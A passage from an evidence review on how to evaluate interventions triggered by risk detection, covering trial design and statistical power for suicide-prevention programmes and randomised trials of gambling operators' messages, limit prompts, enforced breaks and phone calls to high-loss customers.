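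This design measures the effect of the offer because the researchers count everyone they assigned, including people who ignored every message. In the completed trial, only 31% of patients offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training ever engaged with them, as Simon and Shortreed report in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*. A health system deciding whether to run such a programme should take low uptake into account, since its own patients would be just as reluctant. The offer itself can also reassure some people or upset others so much that they avoid care.

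Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, advise against dividing the result by the uptake to estimate what the programme would achieve if everyone accepted, because people who decline might have responded differently from those who accept. Zelen thought this kind of extrapolation possible.

Randomising people without asking them raises an ethical problem. American rules allow it if the study adds no more than minimal risk, does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and would be impracticable if consent were required. The 2016 trial's investigators argued that it met the first condition because the patients were already at high risk and the control group received exactly the care they would have had anyway. Simon and colleagues accept that the design still infringes on autonomy and that many patients would expect a say. The case for it is strongest when the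 intervention is a low-risk addition to normal services, and much weaker when the control group would lose something they could normally get.

Some organisations cannot withhold help from users at high risk. A British gambling operator must act when indicators of harm are strong, and no responsible service would randomly assign someone in immediate danger to receive no help. These organisations can still randomise users between two interventions, or randomly offer or withhold help among users who score just below the threshold for compulsory action. A trial of two interventions shows which works better, but not whether either works better than no intervention.

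### Who counts in the analysis

Randomisation keeps a comparison fair only if the analysts keep the groups intact. An intention-to-treat analysis does this by comparing everyone as assigned, whether or not they received the intervention. A per-protocol analysis compares only those who got what they were assigned.

In the telephone example, 40% of patients accept help and have a 5% risk of harm, while the rest have a 10% risk. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 such patients, half to an offer of useless help and half to no offer. In each group, 80 patients come to harm, and an intention-to-treat analysis correctly finds no effect. A per-protocol analysis compares the 5% rate among those who accepted with the control group's 8%, so the useless help appears to prevent more than a third of the harm. The analysts can't correct this by removing the control patients who would have refused,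 because nobody offered the control group help and so the analysts can't tell who those patients are.

The suicide prevention trial ran into this problem during its safety checks. An ethics board had barred the interim comparisons from using outcome data from people who had actively refused an intervention. At the last check, the remaining data showed a warning sign of increased risk. Simon and Shortreed say the signal fell below the threshold for concern when programmers restored the data from people who had refused. The final analysis, which included everyone, did find more self-harm in the group offered skills training.

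Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the Camden data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. They argue that an intention-to-treat analysis can miss benefits to people who engage. They may be right, but their finding depends on how well recorded characteristics account for who engages. It is a reason to run another trial among patients likely to take part, but it does not overturn the original result.

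### Testing the flag as well as the intervention

A trial that randomises only flagged users tests whether the intervention helps them. It can't show that flagging was worthwhile, because the intervention might have helped randomly chosen people just as much. To test the flag, the organisation also has to offer the intervention to some unflagged or randomly chosen users and compare them with similar users who get no offer.

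Suppose a service has 1 million users, of whom 1% will come to harm, and it flags 10,000 users whose risk is 10%. Suppose also that a message cuts risk by a tenth, whether it goes to flagged users or to randomly chosen ones. The message then prevents ten cases per 1,000 flagged users and one case per 1,000 random users. That difference would justify the detector if the help were a telephone call, which is hard to offer to everyone. But the service can easily message all 1 million users, which would prevent 1,000 cases, compared with 100 if it messaged only flagged users. A trial of flagged users alone could not show this, because it would not measure the message's effect on anyone else.

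Another option is to randomise people between two policies, with the detector choosing whom to help in one group and nobody receiving help in the other. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) describes earlier trials that compared the average outcome of everyone in each group, whether or not the policy had selected them. When the policy selects only a few people, most of the group is unaffected, so the difference between the groups is hard to see.

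*Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (Potash, 2017) showed that a randomised trial comparing two targeting methods, such as two detectors, gives a biased estimate of the difference in their efficiency. If each method has to fill 100 places from half of the population, it goes further down its list than it would if it could choose from the whole population. Because of this work, Chicago's health department was advised to use a survey design in its field trial of a model for targeting lead inspections.

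A test should compare the detector with a simple rule as well as with random choice. Perdomo and colleagues compared a model that used only information about schools and districts with one that also used pupils' own records. Each model picked out the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk. In the simple model's group, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% in the detailed model's group. The researchers argue that an intervention that raised on-time graduation by about five percentage points would work equally well in either group, since both had plenty of room to improve. They did not test this in a trial, and the simple model overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. Still, a detector that does no better than such a rule adds cost and intrusion for little benefit.

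*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk usually did more good than helping people chosen at random. It also found that helping those likely to benefit most could do even more good if likely benefit were easier to estimate.

### How many people a trial needs

For rare harms, even a perfect design may be too small to show anything. A programme that cut the 0.28% six-month suicide rate in REACH VET's highest risk tier by 20% would lower it to 0.224%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

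n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the programme. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these rates:

n = 7.84 × 0.005027 ÷ 0.00056² ≈ 126,000

The trial would need about 252,000 patients in total. REACH VET flags roughly 6,000 a month, so recruitment would take three and a half years even if it never flagged the same patient twice. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a 10% reduction, would take about 531,000 patients per group. If only 30% of patients accepted the help and it cut their risk by 20%, the overall reduction would be 6%, and each group would need about 1.5 million.

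A trial's power depends on the number of events, and those 252,000 patients would produce only about 635 deaths. A trial therefore needs far fewer people if it counts a more common outcome. Simon, Beck and colleagues expected 3.8% of their usual-care patients to attempt suicide within 18 months. At that rate, a trial needs about 9,000 people per group to detect a 20% reduction with 80% power. They planned for 6,500 per group, with 90% power to detect a 25% reduction. They chose 25% because health-system leaders had indicated that they were unlikely to adopt a programme that achieved less.

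However, a fall in attempts does not guarantee a fall in deaths. The intervention can also bias the records by changing which events are recorded. A patient in regular contact with a care manager may be more likely to seek treatment after self-harm, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate. The programme would then appear to increase self-harm. Simon and Shortreed checked for this by repeating their analysis with only the events that led to death or a hospital stay, where patients have less choice about seeking care. They rejected surveys as a solution because the intervention could also affect who replies.

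Pooling trials is the realistic way to get evidence on deaths. Ten trials with 12,600 people in each group would together match the single trial of 252,000 if they tested similar interventions and used the same definitions and follow-up periods. Organisations have to agree on these before they start, because they can't recover data they didn't collect. Another option is to study a whole region. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* reports that the researchers calculated they needed at least 184 suicides a year to detect a 20% fall, and chose a province that had recorded 365 in 2017.

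Linking records makes both approaches cheaper and detects harm that happens outside the service. The Camden researchers combined discharge data from four hospital systems, covering 98% of local residents' hospital stays in the state, with a national index of deaths. Gambling operators, social platforms and chatbot developers would need a lawful way to link trial participants to health, debt or death records, ideally through an independent body that returns only totals for each group. They should arrange this before randomising anyone, and link records the same way for the control group and the group offered help.

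## Sending gamblers automated messages and limit prompts

Gambling operators can run randomised trials more easily than most organisations because their software already records every bet and deposit, and messaging ten thousand customers costs little more than messaging ten. In the trials so far, customers who received an automated message mostly went on to gamble about as much as those who didn't.

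### How play data triggers a message

The operator's system checks each customer's recent play against a set of rules and sends a message when the customer meets them. Auer and Griffiths (2023), in *Nudging Online Gamblers to Withdraw Money*, give the exact rules for two messages from the Dutch national lottery's gambling site. A customer who won more than €250 the day before gets a suggestion to spend some of it on a dinner or a treat. A second message points out that the customer rarely cashes out. It goes to customers who meet four conditions:

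- they deposited at least €500 in the past 30 days
- they withdrew less than 20% of that amount
- they gambled on at least five of the past seven days
- they lost money the day before.

Someone who deposited €800, withdrew €100, played on six days and lost yesterday would get the second message, but not if they had withdrawn €200 instead. The system sends each customer at most one message a week and doesn't repeat a message within three months.

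A pop-up message interrupts play at a set point, such as after an hour. Personalised feedback tells customers how much they have bet, won and lost, and some versions compare them with other players. A limit prompt asks customers to cap their deposits, and an enforced break locks them out for a few minutes. GambleAware, a British charity, found that many operators begin with messages and phone calls about safer-gambling tools. If risky play continues, operators may impose limits or suspend the account.

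### Pop-ups and personalised feedback

Early experiments on gambling machines were encouraging. In one by Stewart and Wohl, players who saw a pop-up reminder of their spending limit were more likely to keep to it, as cited in *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014). Pop-ups did less on real gambling sites. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports that early studies by Auer and Griffiths found that automated pop-ups stopped only a very small proportion of players. The question is still open, and researchers are running a new 80-person randomised trial in a laboratory fitted out as a bar, where participants believe they are risking their own money. Its protocol, *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*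 (2025), identifies lack of realism as a particular weakness of earlier pop-up research.

Studies of personalised feedback have reported better results, but with weaker designs. In the 2015 study by Auer and Griffiths, customers who saw feedback after volunteering for a tracking tool went on to spend less than matched customers. A 2020 study of 7,314 Swedish customers found that those who read messages about their play bet less over the next seven days. *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) studied Norwegian players who received a reminder when they passed 80% of their own loss limit. These players cut their gambling more than matched players did, but *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* (Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant change among the highest spenders.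 None of these studies randomised customers. Auer works for Neccton, a company that sells player-tracking software to operators.

The Dutch withdrawal study has the same weakness. Auer and Griffiths compared customers who read a message with customers who did not, matching them on age, gender and the previous week's bets, deposits and losses. Among all matched customers, 18% of those who read the message about rarely cashing out withdrew money that day, compared with 10% of the others. Among the quarter who had deposited the most, at least €364 in a week, the figures were 22% and 10%. The overall difference was larger for the message about a recent win (38% against 14%), but among the heaviest depositors it was smaller (27% against 17%) and not statistically significant.

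The messages may have caused little of these differences. To read a message, a customer had to open the part of the site that shows bets, deposits and withdrawals, and then click on the message. People who do that may already be thinking about taking money out. The researchers could match only 38% of the cases, and did not match on how much money was in the account. They also measured withdrawals on a single day, not later bets or losses, so a customer who withdrew €200 on Monday and deposited it again on Tuesday would count as a success.

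### Prompts to set a deposit limit

Randomised trials of limit prompts avoid the bias that arises when gamblers choose whether to read a message. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring studied new customers of Paf, a publicly run gambling company in Finland's Åland Islands. Paf randomly assigned everyone who started to register, before it had any data on their play, so the prompts did not target at-risk users. Three groups got a single prompt to choose a weekly deposit limit of any size, and the control group got none. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 customers who mainly played online slots.

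| When the prompt appeared | Set a limit | Raised or removed it later (share of those who set one) | Lost money over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (control group) | 6.5% | 40.6% | 79.2% |
| During registration | 45.0% | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% | 80.5% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% | 77.5% |

The prompts made customers three to seven times as likely to set a limit, but net losses did not differ significantly. Among customers who lost money, those who saw a prompt lost an estimated 8% less, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 7% more. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The most active tenth of customers are the most likely to come to harm, but the trial had only about 100 of them in each group. Their interval runs from 30% less to 56% more, which is too wide to tell whether the prompts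 reduced their losses.

Many customers probably gambled too little for a limit to affect them. The median customer gambled on only three of the 90 days, and about a quarter never came back after the first day. Others set limits too high to matter much (one in 20 of those who set a weekly limit at registration chose €500 or more), and about a third of prompted customers who set a limit later raised or removed it. A grant from Paf paid for Ivanova's doctoral position.

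Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, tested messages on established customers of four Australian betting sites. The operators selected customers who had bet on at least five of the past 30 days, whether or not their play looked risky. All had already declined to set a limit. The operators randomly assigned 31,989 customers to receive messages or nothing, and the main analysis covered the 26,560 who met the entry criteria. Within five days, 0.71% of the customers messaged had set a limit, compared with 0.08% of the control group. That is about one extra limit for every 160 customers messaged. Neither the wording nor the choice between email and a notice in the account made a clear difference.

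Heirene and Gainsbury also compared 153 customers who chose to set a limit with 153 who did not, over the 90 days before and after. Those who set limits reduced their betting and losses more, at least among customers who had been betting low or middling amounts. Heirene and Gainsbury conclude that limits may be an effective way to reduce gambling. They adjusted for earlier gambling, but the customers who set limits may already have decided to cut down.

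At the levels of past gambling where the difference was significant, limit-setters' net losses fell by roughly A$270 to A$480 more than other customers' over 90 days. Only an extra 0.63% of messaged customers set a limit, so even if the limits caused the whole difference, the messages reduced losses by just A$2 or A$3 per customer messaged. The messages cost so little that this could still be worthwhile, but it would not noticeably reduce harm across a customer base. Responsible Wagering Australia, an industry body, paid for part of the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

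Comparing people who choose to set limits with those who don't can make limits look more or less effective than they are. *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* reports that, among the heaviest players, those who had set limits gambled less a year later. In the Paf trial's control group, customers who set a limit without a prompt lost more than those who set none, probably because they already knew they had trouble controlling their spending. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024) counts the fall in gambling among Heirene and Gainsbury's limit-setters as evidence that such tools have potential, although that part of the study was not randomised.

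The design of a limit-setting tool can change the limits people choose. In a trial that GambleAware commissioned, bet365 randomly assigned customers to a menu of limits going up to £100,000, a menu that stopped at £250, or an empty box. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools* (2021) reports that customers who set a limit using the £250 menu or the empty box chose limits nearly 50% lower on average and deposited less. But only 4% of customers used the tool, so even a large effect on them would barely change the average for all customers.

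A follow-up trial with bet365, also funded by GambleAware, added commitment devices, which are voluntary arrangements meant to help people stick to their intentions. Deposits did not change significantly, and fewer customers seemed to set a limit (Behavioural Insights Team, 2021). An operator that adds steps to a tool to strengthen it should therefore check whether they discourage people from using it.

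Many bettors are reluctant to set deposit limits, even without extra steps. In a survey at the start of a trial of limit messages, Gambling Research Australia (2022) found that 61% of regular bettors without a deposit limit said they were unlikely to set one.

### Prompts for customers picked by their gambling

Flagged customers might respond better, since a limit is more relevant to them. Some evidence comes from the Behavioural Insights Team's first trials, with bet365 and Sky Betting and Gaming. Heirene and Gainsbury explain that the operators messaged customers who had set off their risk systems, for example by using several payment methods. In one trial, an email that let customers reach the limit-setting tool in fewer steps raised the share setting a limit from about 6.5% to 8%. The team saw no effect on money or time spent gambling. Since the comparison group got the standard email,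 the trial can't show whether emailing flagged customers is better than not emailing them.

Danske Bank flagged UK customers who spent at least £150 on gambling in 30 days and randomly assigned 9,701 of them to get one of two messages in its app or no message. One message advertised the bank's free spending limits and gambling blocks, and the other also asked customers to guess how much they spent on gambling each month. Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) followed the customers' gambling payments for 11 weeks. Settlements between the Gambling Commission and operators funded the study.

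About 64% of customers opened their message, but hardly any acted on it. The share who set up a limit or block was 1.1% with the first message, 0.8% with the second and 1.0% with no message. Weekly gambling deposits were 1.2% and 3.0% lower in the two message groups, but neither difference was significant. The team argues that the effect may be real because the results pointed the same way on several measures, including slightly higher use of the tools. But tool use was lower with the second message than with none. The deposit figures are a reason to run a larger trial. The team also recommends letting customers set limits in the app without contacting staff. That change should come first if the effort of setting a limit is what stops people.

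### Lessons and self-tests that customers cannot skip

Making a message compulsory solves the problem of low uptake, at least in theory. Norsk Tipping's lessons for new casino customers came in three versions: optional before play, compulsory before play, and compulsory after the first game. The lessons made no difference to later gambling and did not increase the use of safer-gambling tools.

Arshad and colleagues did find that compulsory lessons before play went with lower theoretical loss than optional ones. The result is less straightforward than it sounds. Their estimates imply these median theoretical losses across all games in the first week:

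| Lesson before play | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 86 kroner | 76 kroner |
| Video | 78 kroner | 82 kroner |

The control group's median loss was about 84 kroner. Compulsory delivery was therefore associated with lower losses for the quiz but slightly higher losses for the video.

Norsk Tipping assigned the versions at random, so comparing the compulsory quiz with the optional one is fair. The comparison suggests that an operator that has already decided to use a quiz might do better to make it compulsory. It can't show whether a compulsory quiz is better than no quiz, because this analysis left out the control group. The differences between the versions could also plausibly be due to chance, since the researchers made several comparisons on each of eight gambling measures and most of the first-week differences faded over 12 weeks.

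The researchers did not measure whether the lessons corrected anyone's beliefs, so they can't tell whether customers learned nothing or learned something and gambled as before. Norway's compulsory loss limits may also have left less room for improvement. Funding for Arshad's work came from a research contract that the Karolinska Institute won by open tender.

Compulsory questionnaires have worked no better. *Mandatory verses voluntary self-tests for new online casino customers* (Jonsson, Lakew and Lindner, 2025) reports a trial at Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned gambling operator. The trial, which again did not first identify at-risk users, randomly assigned 1,825 new casino customers to receive no message, up to four invitations to test their own gambling, or a test they had to take before playing. In the compulsory group, 39% completed the test, compared with 5% of those invited. Most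 of the others in the compulsory group bypassed the test, which they could do with the browser's back button.

Many gamblers who completed the compulsory test did not take it seriously. About a third spent less than three seconds on each statement, and 46% scored zero on all 15 statements, although some of them may have answered truthfully. An operator that treats a zero score as proof of low risk could therefore miss people with gambling problems.

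Over the next four weeks, the three groups did not differ significantly in theoretical loss, net loss, or days or time spent gambling. Average theoretical loss fell from 758 to 315 kronor (58%) in the compulsory group and from 623 to 309 kronor (50%) in the group that received no message. Without the no-message group for comparison, the 58% fall would have looked like a large effect of the message.

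### Enforced breaks

An enforced break doesn't require customers to read or agree to anything. Norsk Tipping already imposed a 90-second break on anyone who gambled online for an hour without stopping, in effect a simple rule for flagging customers. In April and May 2020, it randomly assigned customers who reached that point to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. Some also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day. The trial covered 21,129 players and almost 157,000 breaks.

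Players stayed away disproportionately longer after a 15-minute break than after shorter breaks. But the length of the break did not affect how much their betting changed between the hour before the break and the hour after they returned. Feedback on the day's results had no additional effect, which is a reason to doubt the more favourable findings from non-randomised studies.

The trial compared longer breaks with a short one, and no group played without a break. Longer breaks could still reduce total losses if players don't make up the lost time later, but neither of the trial's two main measures captured total losses.

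In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) followed players until the end of July, after everyone had gone back to 90-second breaks. Most of the effect on how long players stayed away disappeared, and the rest was mainly among those who had been through many 15-minute breaks. The longer break seems to interrupt play while it is in force, without teaching most players to stop sooner.

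Breaks could also make some people keener to play. In a laboratory experiment with 141 students playing simulated blackjack, craving was higher after an eight-minute break than after a three-minute break or none. No real money was at stake and the students had played for only 15 minutes, so the result may not apply to regular gamblers. A study of 7,190 Norwegian players of gambling terminals found that those given a forced 90-second break spent more in the next 24 hours than those who had stopped just short of an hour. But people who play until the system stops them are probably heavier gamblers anyway.

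### Trials that measure harm

Nearly all these studies measured gambling activity or use of a tool, which are only intermediate outcomes. Wright, Quigley and Dymond (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Electronic Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment*, measured gambling harms. They randomly assigned 83 people in the UK with at least moderate gambling problems, based on questionnaire scores, to an online programme or an active control condition. The programme combined personal feedback, comparison with other gamblers, information and advice on avoiding relapse. Over 12 weeks, harms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

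With about 40 people in each group, this pilot was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, which is a lot to expect from a brief online programme. Larger trials with similar measures are scarce. Clune and colleagues found only eight randomised trials among the 166 articles they reviewed on preventing gambling harm, and concluded that evidence was lacking on what works across a population. An operator could help fill this gap by randomly assigning flagged customers to receive a message or no message, then sending both groups the same questionnaire on debt and gambling problems several months later.

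## Phoning or writing to high-loss gamblers

Automated messages have mostly left gambling unchanged, but phone calls from staff seem to do more. In a Norwegian randomised trial, heavy gamblers whom the operator phoned cut their gambling more than those it did not contact, and the difference lasted a year.

### What happens in a call

The callers are the operator's own staff, trained in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing and avoids judging or arguing. Norsk Tipping in Norway and Svenska Spel in Sweden use similar steps:

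1. The caller explains who they are and why they are calling, and asks permission to go on.
2. They ask how much the customer thinks they have lost.
3. They offer to give the true figure, and do so if the customer agrees.
4. They ask open questions, reflect back what the customer says and encourage any talk of cutting down.
5. If the customer wants to change, they help to set or lower a limit, or to self-exclude.
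6. They help the customer make a plan and sum up what the two of them have agreed.

In *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020), the Norwegian callers said at the start that they were calling because the customer was among those who had lost the most money in the past year. The calls lasted six minutes on average, and the longest took 45 minutes.

Customers are often surprised to learn how much they have lost. They typically guess between 20% and 60% of the real amount, according to Jonsson in *New research*, a blog post about the trial. A caller might then ask someone who lost 75,000 kroner last year whether they plan to set aside the same amount for next year. Almost everyone says no, and most are then willing to lower their loss limit. Only about 1% wanted to know how to contact a gambling helpline, so the calls mainly get limits changed and hardly ever lead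 to treatment.

### The Norwegian trial

The trial's participants came from the 0.5% of Norsk Tipping's customers who had lost the most over the previous 12 months, about 10,000 people. The researchers formed 1,003 trios of the same sex and similar age and losses, and randomly assigned one person in each trio to a call, one to a letter and one to no contact. The letter covered the same topics as the call, with the customer's own figures, questions to think about and ways to cut down. On average, participants were 53 years old and had lost 88,197 kroner (roughly €9,000) in 2016.

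Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020), in *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, give the results after a year. Theoretical loss fell in all three groups, compared with the 12 weeks before the contact:

| Group (1,003 people each) | Completed the call or received the letter | Fall after 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 633 | 29% | 30% |
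| Letter | 964 | 15% | 13% |
| No contact | – | 3% | 7% |

The 12-month figures come from a per-protocol analysis of 596 trios. The analysis included a trio only if one member had completed the call and another had received the letter. Dropping whole trios preserves the matching on age, sex and losses, but the no-contact group still included people who would have refused a call.

In the intention-to-treat analysis, the call also worked better than no contact (P < 0.001), but the effect per person assigned must be smaller than the effect in the table. If the call did nothing for the 37% who never completed it, an extra fall of 23 percentage points among the others becomes 14 or 15 points across the whole group, which is still large for a six-minute call.

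The letter beat no contact only in the intention-to-treat analysis. Although 96% of the letters arrived, the per-protocol analysis excluded about 400 trios, mostly because the person assigned to a phone call had not completed one, so it had less power to detect the letter's smaller effect.

The 7% fall in the no-contact group probably reflects regression to the mean. It was fairly modest, perhaps because the trial selected people on a whole year's losses. An operator that flags customers after one bad week should expect a much bigger fall without any intervention.

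Most customers gambled less without leaving. More than 93% were still with Norsk Tipping a year later. Customers in the phone group were also more likely than the others to have lowered their loss limits. The researchers randomly chose some of the customers they had contacted for a second contact, which helped only those who had said during the first call that they would like one.

Norsk Tipping had no say in the trial's design or in what the researchers published. But the trial measured only gambling with the company, and the researchers didn't ask participants about debt or gambling problems. The lasting change they found was therefore in an intermediate outcome.

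### Who responded best

Two later analyses looked at which customers benefited most. Jonsson and colleagues sorted participants by the games they played. A letter worked about as well as a call for people who mainly played the lottery, but a call worked better for those who mainly played casino games or video lottery terminals (a type of gambling machine). For sports bettors, the call's advantage appeared only after several months. By the end of the call, staff judged 58% of the casino players ready to change, compared with 26% of the lottery players.

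A 2023 follow-up, summarised in Stockholm University's *Jakob Jonsson*, compared the 596 people who completed a call with their matched controls. The call was associated with larger reductions among customers with low, medium and high theoretical loss, and the largest were in the high-loss group. It seemed to work best for men, for young and middle-aged customers, and for people who played casino games or bet on sports.

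These results are encouraging, because people who lose heavily are the ones an operator most needs to influence, and the trials of automated messages included too few of them to show much. Part of the pattern may arise because people who lose more have more to cut. Both analyses also excluded customers who didn't complete a call. The results are a reasonable guide to whom an operator should phone first, but they aren't strong enough to justify leaving anyone off the call list.

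### The Swedish study

*Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* is a non-randomised comparison of 1,420 Svenska Spel customers who completed a call between September 2019 and April 2020 with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts. Over the next four weeks, 10% of the customers who completed a call set or lowered a limit, compared with 5% of those who did not answer, and 11% self-excluded, compared with 8%. The share who stopped gambling with Svenska Spel did not differ significantly (18% against 15%).

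The comparison depends on the two groups being alike, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. In the study protocol, *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator*, Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues (2020) point out that money problems can leave gamblers without a working phone or lead them to change numbers. If people in that position are also less able to control their gambling, the call will look more effective than it was. It could also look less effective than it was, if people in the deepest trouble are the most likely to self-exclude without being asked.

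In the records, the customers reached were older, included fewer women and had lost more in the previous four weeks (an average of 23,585 kronor against 20,485). After adjusting for these differences and for the games people played, the researchers still found that customers who completed a call had 2.3 times the odds of setting a limit and 1.6 times the odds of self-excluding. Unrecorded differences, such as motivation, could explain part of these higher odds.

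The study also left out 241 people who answered but refused to talk. That removes reluctant customers from one side only, because the group who never answered must include many who would have refused as well. A harsh check is to put the 241 back and assume that none of them took any action:

| Within four weeks | Completed a call | Not reached | Completed or refused a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set or lowered a limit | 9.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
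| Self-excluded | 10.8% | 7.6% | 9.3% |

The difference in limits survives. The difference in self-exclusion halves, to 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Both outcomes also partly measure whether staff did their job, because the four weeks began on the day of the call and callers helped willing customers to set limits or self-exclude. A one-day self-exclusion counts the same as a three-year one, and the figures don't show how long customers kept their limits.

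The researchers thought it would be unethical to randomly withhold calls from high-risk gamblers, although the Norwegian trial had done so. Three of the four researchers worked for Svenska Spel, and two of those three had made calls themselves. The study is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that a result similar to Norway's can occur in a competitive market, where customers can choose from many other companies.

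### Would it work with other flags?

Neither study tested a machine-learning model. The Norwegian study selected customers by ranking them by losses. Svenska Spel flagged customers who had lost more than about €9,000 in a year, younger customers who had lost more than about €900 in a month, and anyone whose answers to an online self-test suggested a gambling problem. Losses prompted about 80% of its calls. A model might find people in trouble who have not yet lost so much, but the calls seem to work in large part by revealing a shocking total, which a caller would not have for these people.

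Studies of customers flagged by software are less convincing so far. The Dutch national lottery used tracking software to help choose whom to phone or email. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) matched 1,592 of these customers with similar ones whom the lottery had not contacted. Deposits changed more favourably than the matched group's for 66% of customers who were phoned and 62% of those who were emailed, and the difference between the two was not significant. Auer and Griffiths assumed that chance alone would produce 50%. But they usually compared each customer with the average of several people, and a few people who sharply increase their deposits can pull that average up. The typical customer might therefore beat it more than half the time even if the contact did nothing. The researchers also couldn't match the heaviest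 spenders, because the lottery had contacted all of them.

Norsk Tipping now phones some customers because its own tracking system rates them as high-risk. A 2026 study included 4,752 of these customers, among others. According to Landauer's review of the study in the research digest The BASIS, 57% completed a call and nearly 44% lowered their loss limit during it. Gambling fell over the next 12 weeks, but the study had no control group. The falls were among the largest for customers who had recently become high-risk and among the smallest for long-term high-risk customers. Recent cases may be easier to help, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

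A better test is under way at Norsk Rikstoto, which has a monopoly on horse betting in Norway. The University of Bergen's *Study on the Impact of Motivational Calls to High Risk Horse Gamblers* randomly assigns 195 customers aged 18 to 50 to a call or to a control group and follows their betting. An algorithm that runs daily had rated each customer as high-risk on at least five of the past 30 days. If the groups are equal in size, the trial will probably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a null result would not rule out a smaller but still useful benefit.

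The setting also limits how far the Norwegian result applies elsewhere. Norsk Tipping had almost 80% of the country's regulated market, and its customers already had to set a loss limit before playing, so callers could suggest lowering an existing limit. In a market with dozens of licensed companies, a customer who cuts back with one can more easily carry on with another, and neither the Norwegian nor the Swedish study had data on gambling with other companies. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, describes the evidence that calls affect later gambling as indicative in *Evidence theme 4* and says much remains unknown about their effect on harm.

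### What it costs, and who would pay

Staff spend far more than six minutes on each six-minute call. Håkansson and colleagues report that Svenska Spel had two to three full-time callers during the study. Over eight months they completed 1,420 calls, or 60 to 90 a month per employee, about three or four per working day. The rest of their time presumably went on unanswered calls, preparation, notes and training. If an employee costs €6,000 a month, each completed call costs roughly €70 to €100.

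The larger cost to the operator is lost revenue. Before the Norwegian trial, participants' theoretical loss averaged about 5,500 kroner every four weeks. An extra fall of 23 percentage points is therefore worth about 1,270 kroner, or roughly €130, every four weeks. Within a month, the operator loses more expected income than it spent on the call. Over a year, it loses around €1,700 per customer reached, and the customer benefits by the same amount.

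A letter produced about a quarter of the extra reduction that a phone call did, at a tiny fraction of the staff cost. An operator with few staff to make calls could therefore write to all its high-loss customers and phone only those who play casino games, use gambling machines or bet on sports.

State-owned companies can accept the loss of income more easily than firms that answer to shareholders. Norsk Tipping has made the calls permanent and now phones thousands of customers a year, according to *Care calls* (2026), a presentation by the company. Commercial operators seem less keen. Lakew and Lindner read the plans of Swedish licence holders and found that many presented harmful gambling as a problem of a small vulnerable group. Lakew and Lindner think this helps to justify doing little for everyone else. The Dutch regulator surveyed 139 people in self-help groups for gambling problems,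 and 68% said an operator had never had a meaningful conversation with them about their gambling, according to SBC News' *KSA uncovers contact concerns with problem gamblers* (2025). That figure probably overstates the neglect, since customers helped by an early call may never have needed a self-help group.

Some companies phone customers on a large scale. *Real world trial* (Sarkar, 2026), a conference paper from the gambling software company Playtech, describes three brands that did this. Their staff tried for up to 12 days to reach high-risk customers, sent up to three messages if they failed, and then imposed a monthly loss limit on anyone they still could not contact. Average losses per day of gambling were 45% lower in the five days after the intervention than in the five days before. Over 15 days, the reduction was 36%. The study had no control group and a short follow-up, so these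 figures are weak evidence of the calls' effect.

The imposed limit is still a good idea, because customers can't escape the intervention by ignoring the phone. Jonsson argued in his doctoral thesis that this kind of contact has to be mandatory to be effective. But if a rule only required operators to attempt a call, they could easily comply by calling at times when nobody answers. Regulators could instead require operators to report how many conversations they complete, and to cap the losses of high-risk customers they fail to reach.

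## Acting on suicide-risk flags in health care

If a health service can't reach a flagged patient by phone, it can still change their treatment, which gambling operators can't do. In two programmes where the patient's own clinic acted on the flag, recorded suicide attempts fell, though neither study showed a fall in deaths. Programmes that mostly sent patients messages did not reduce self-harm, and one of them probably increased it.

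### How REACH VET handles a flag

The VA repeats the same steps every month:

1. The model scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities.
2. A coordinator at the facility sees the names on a dashboard, works out which clinician should act and alerts them.
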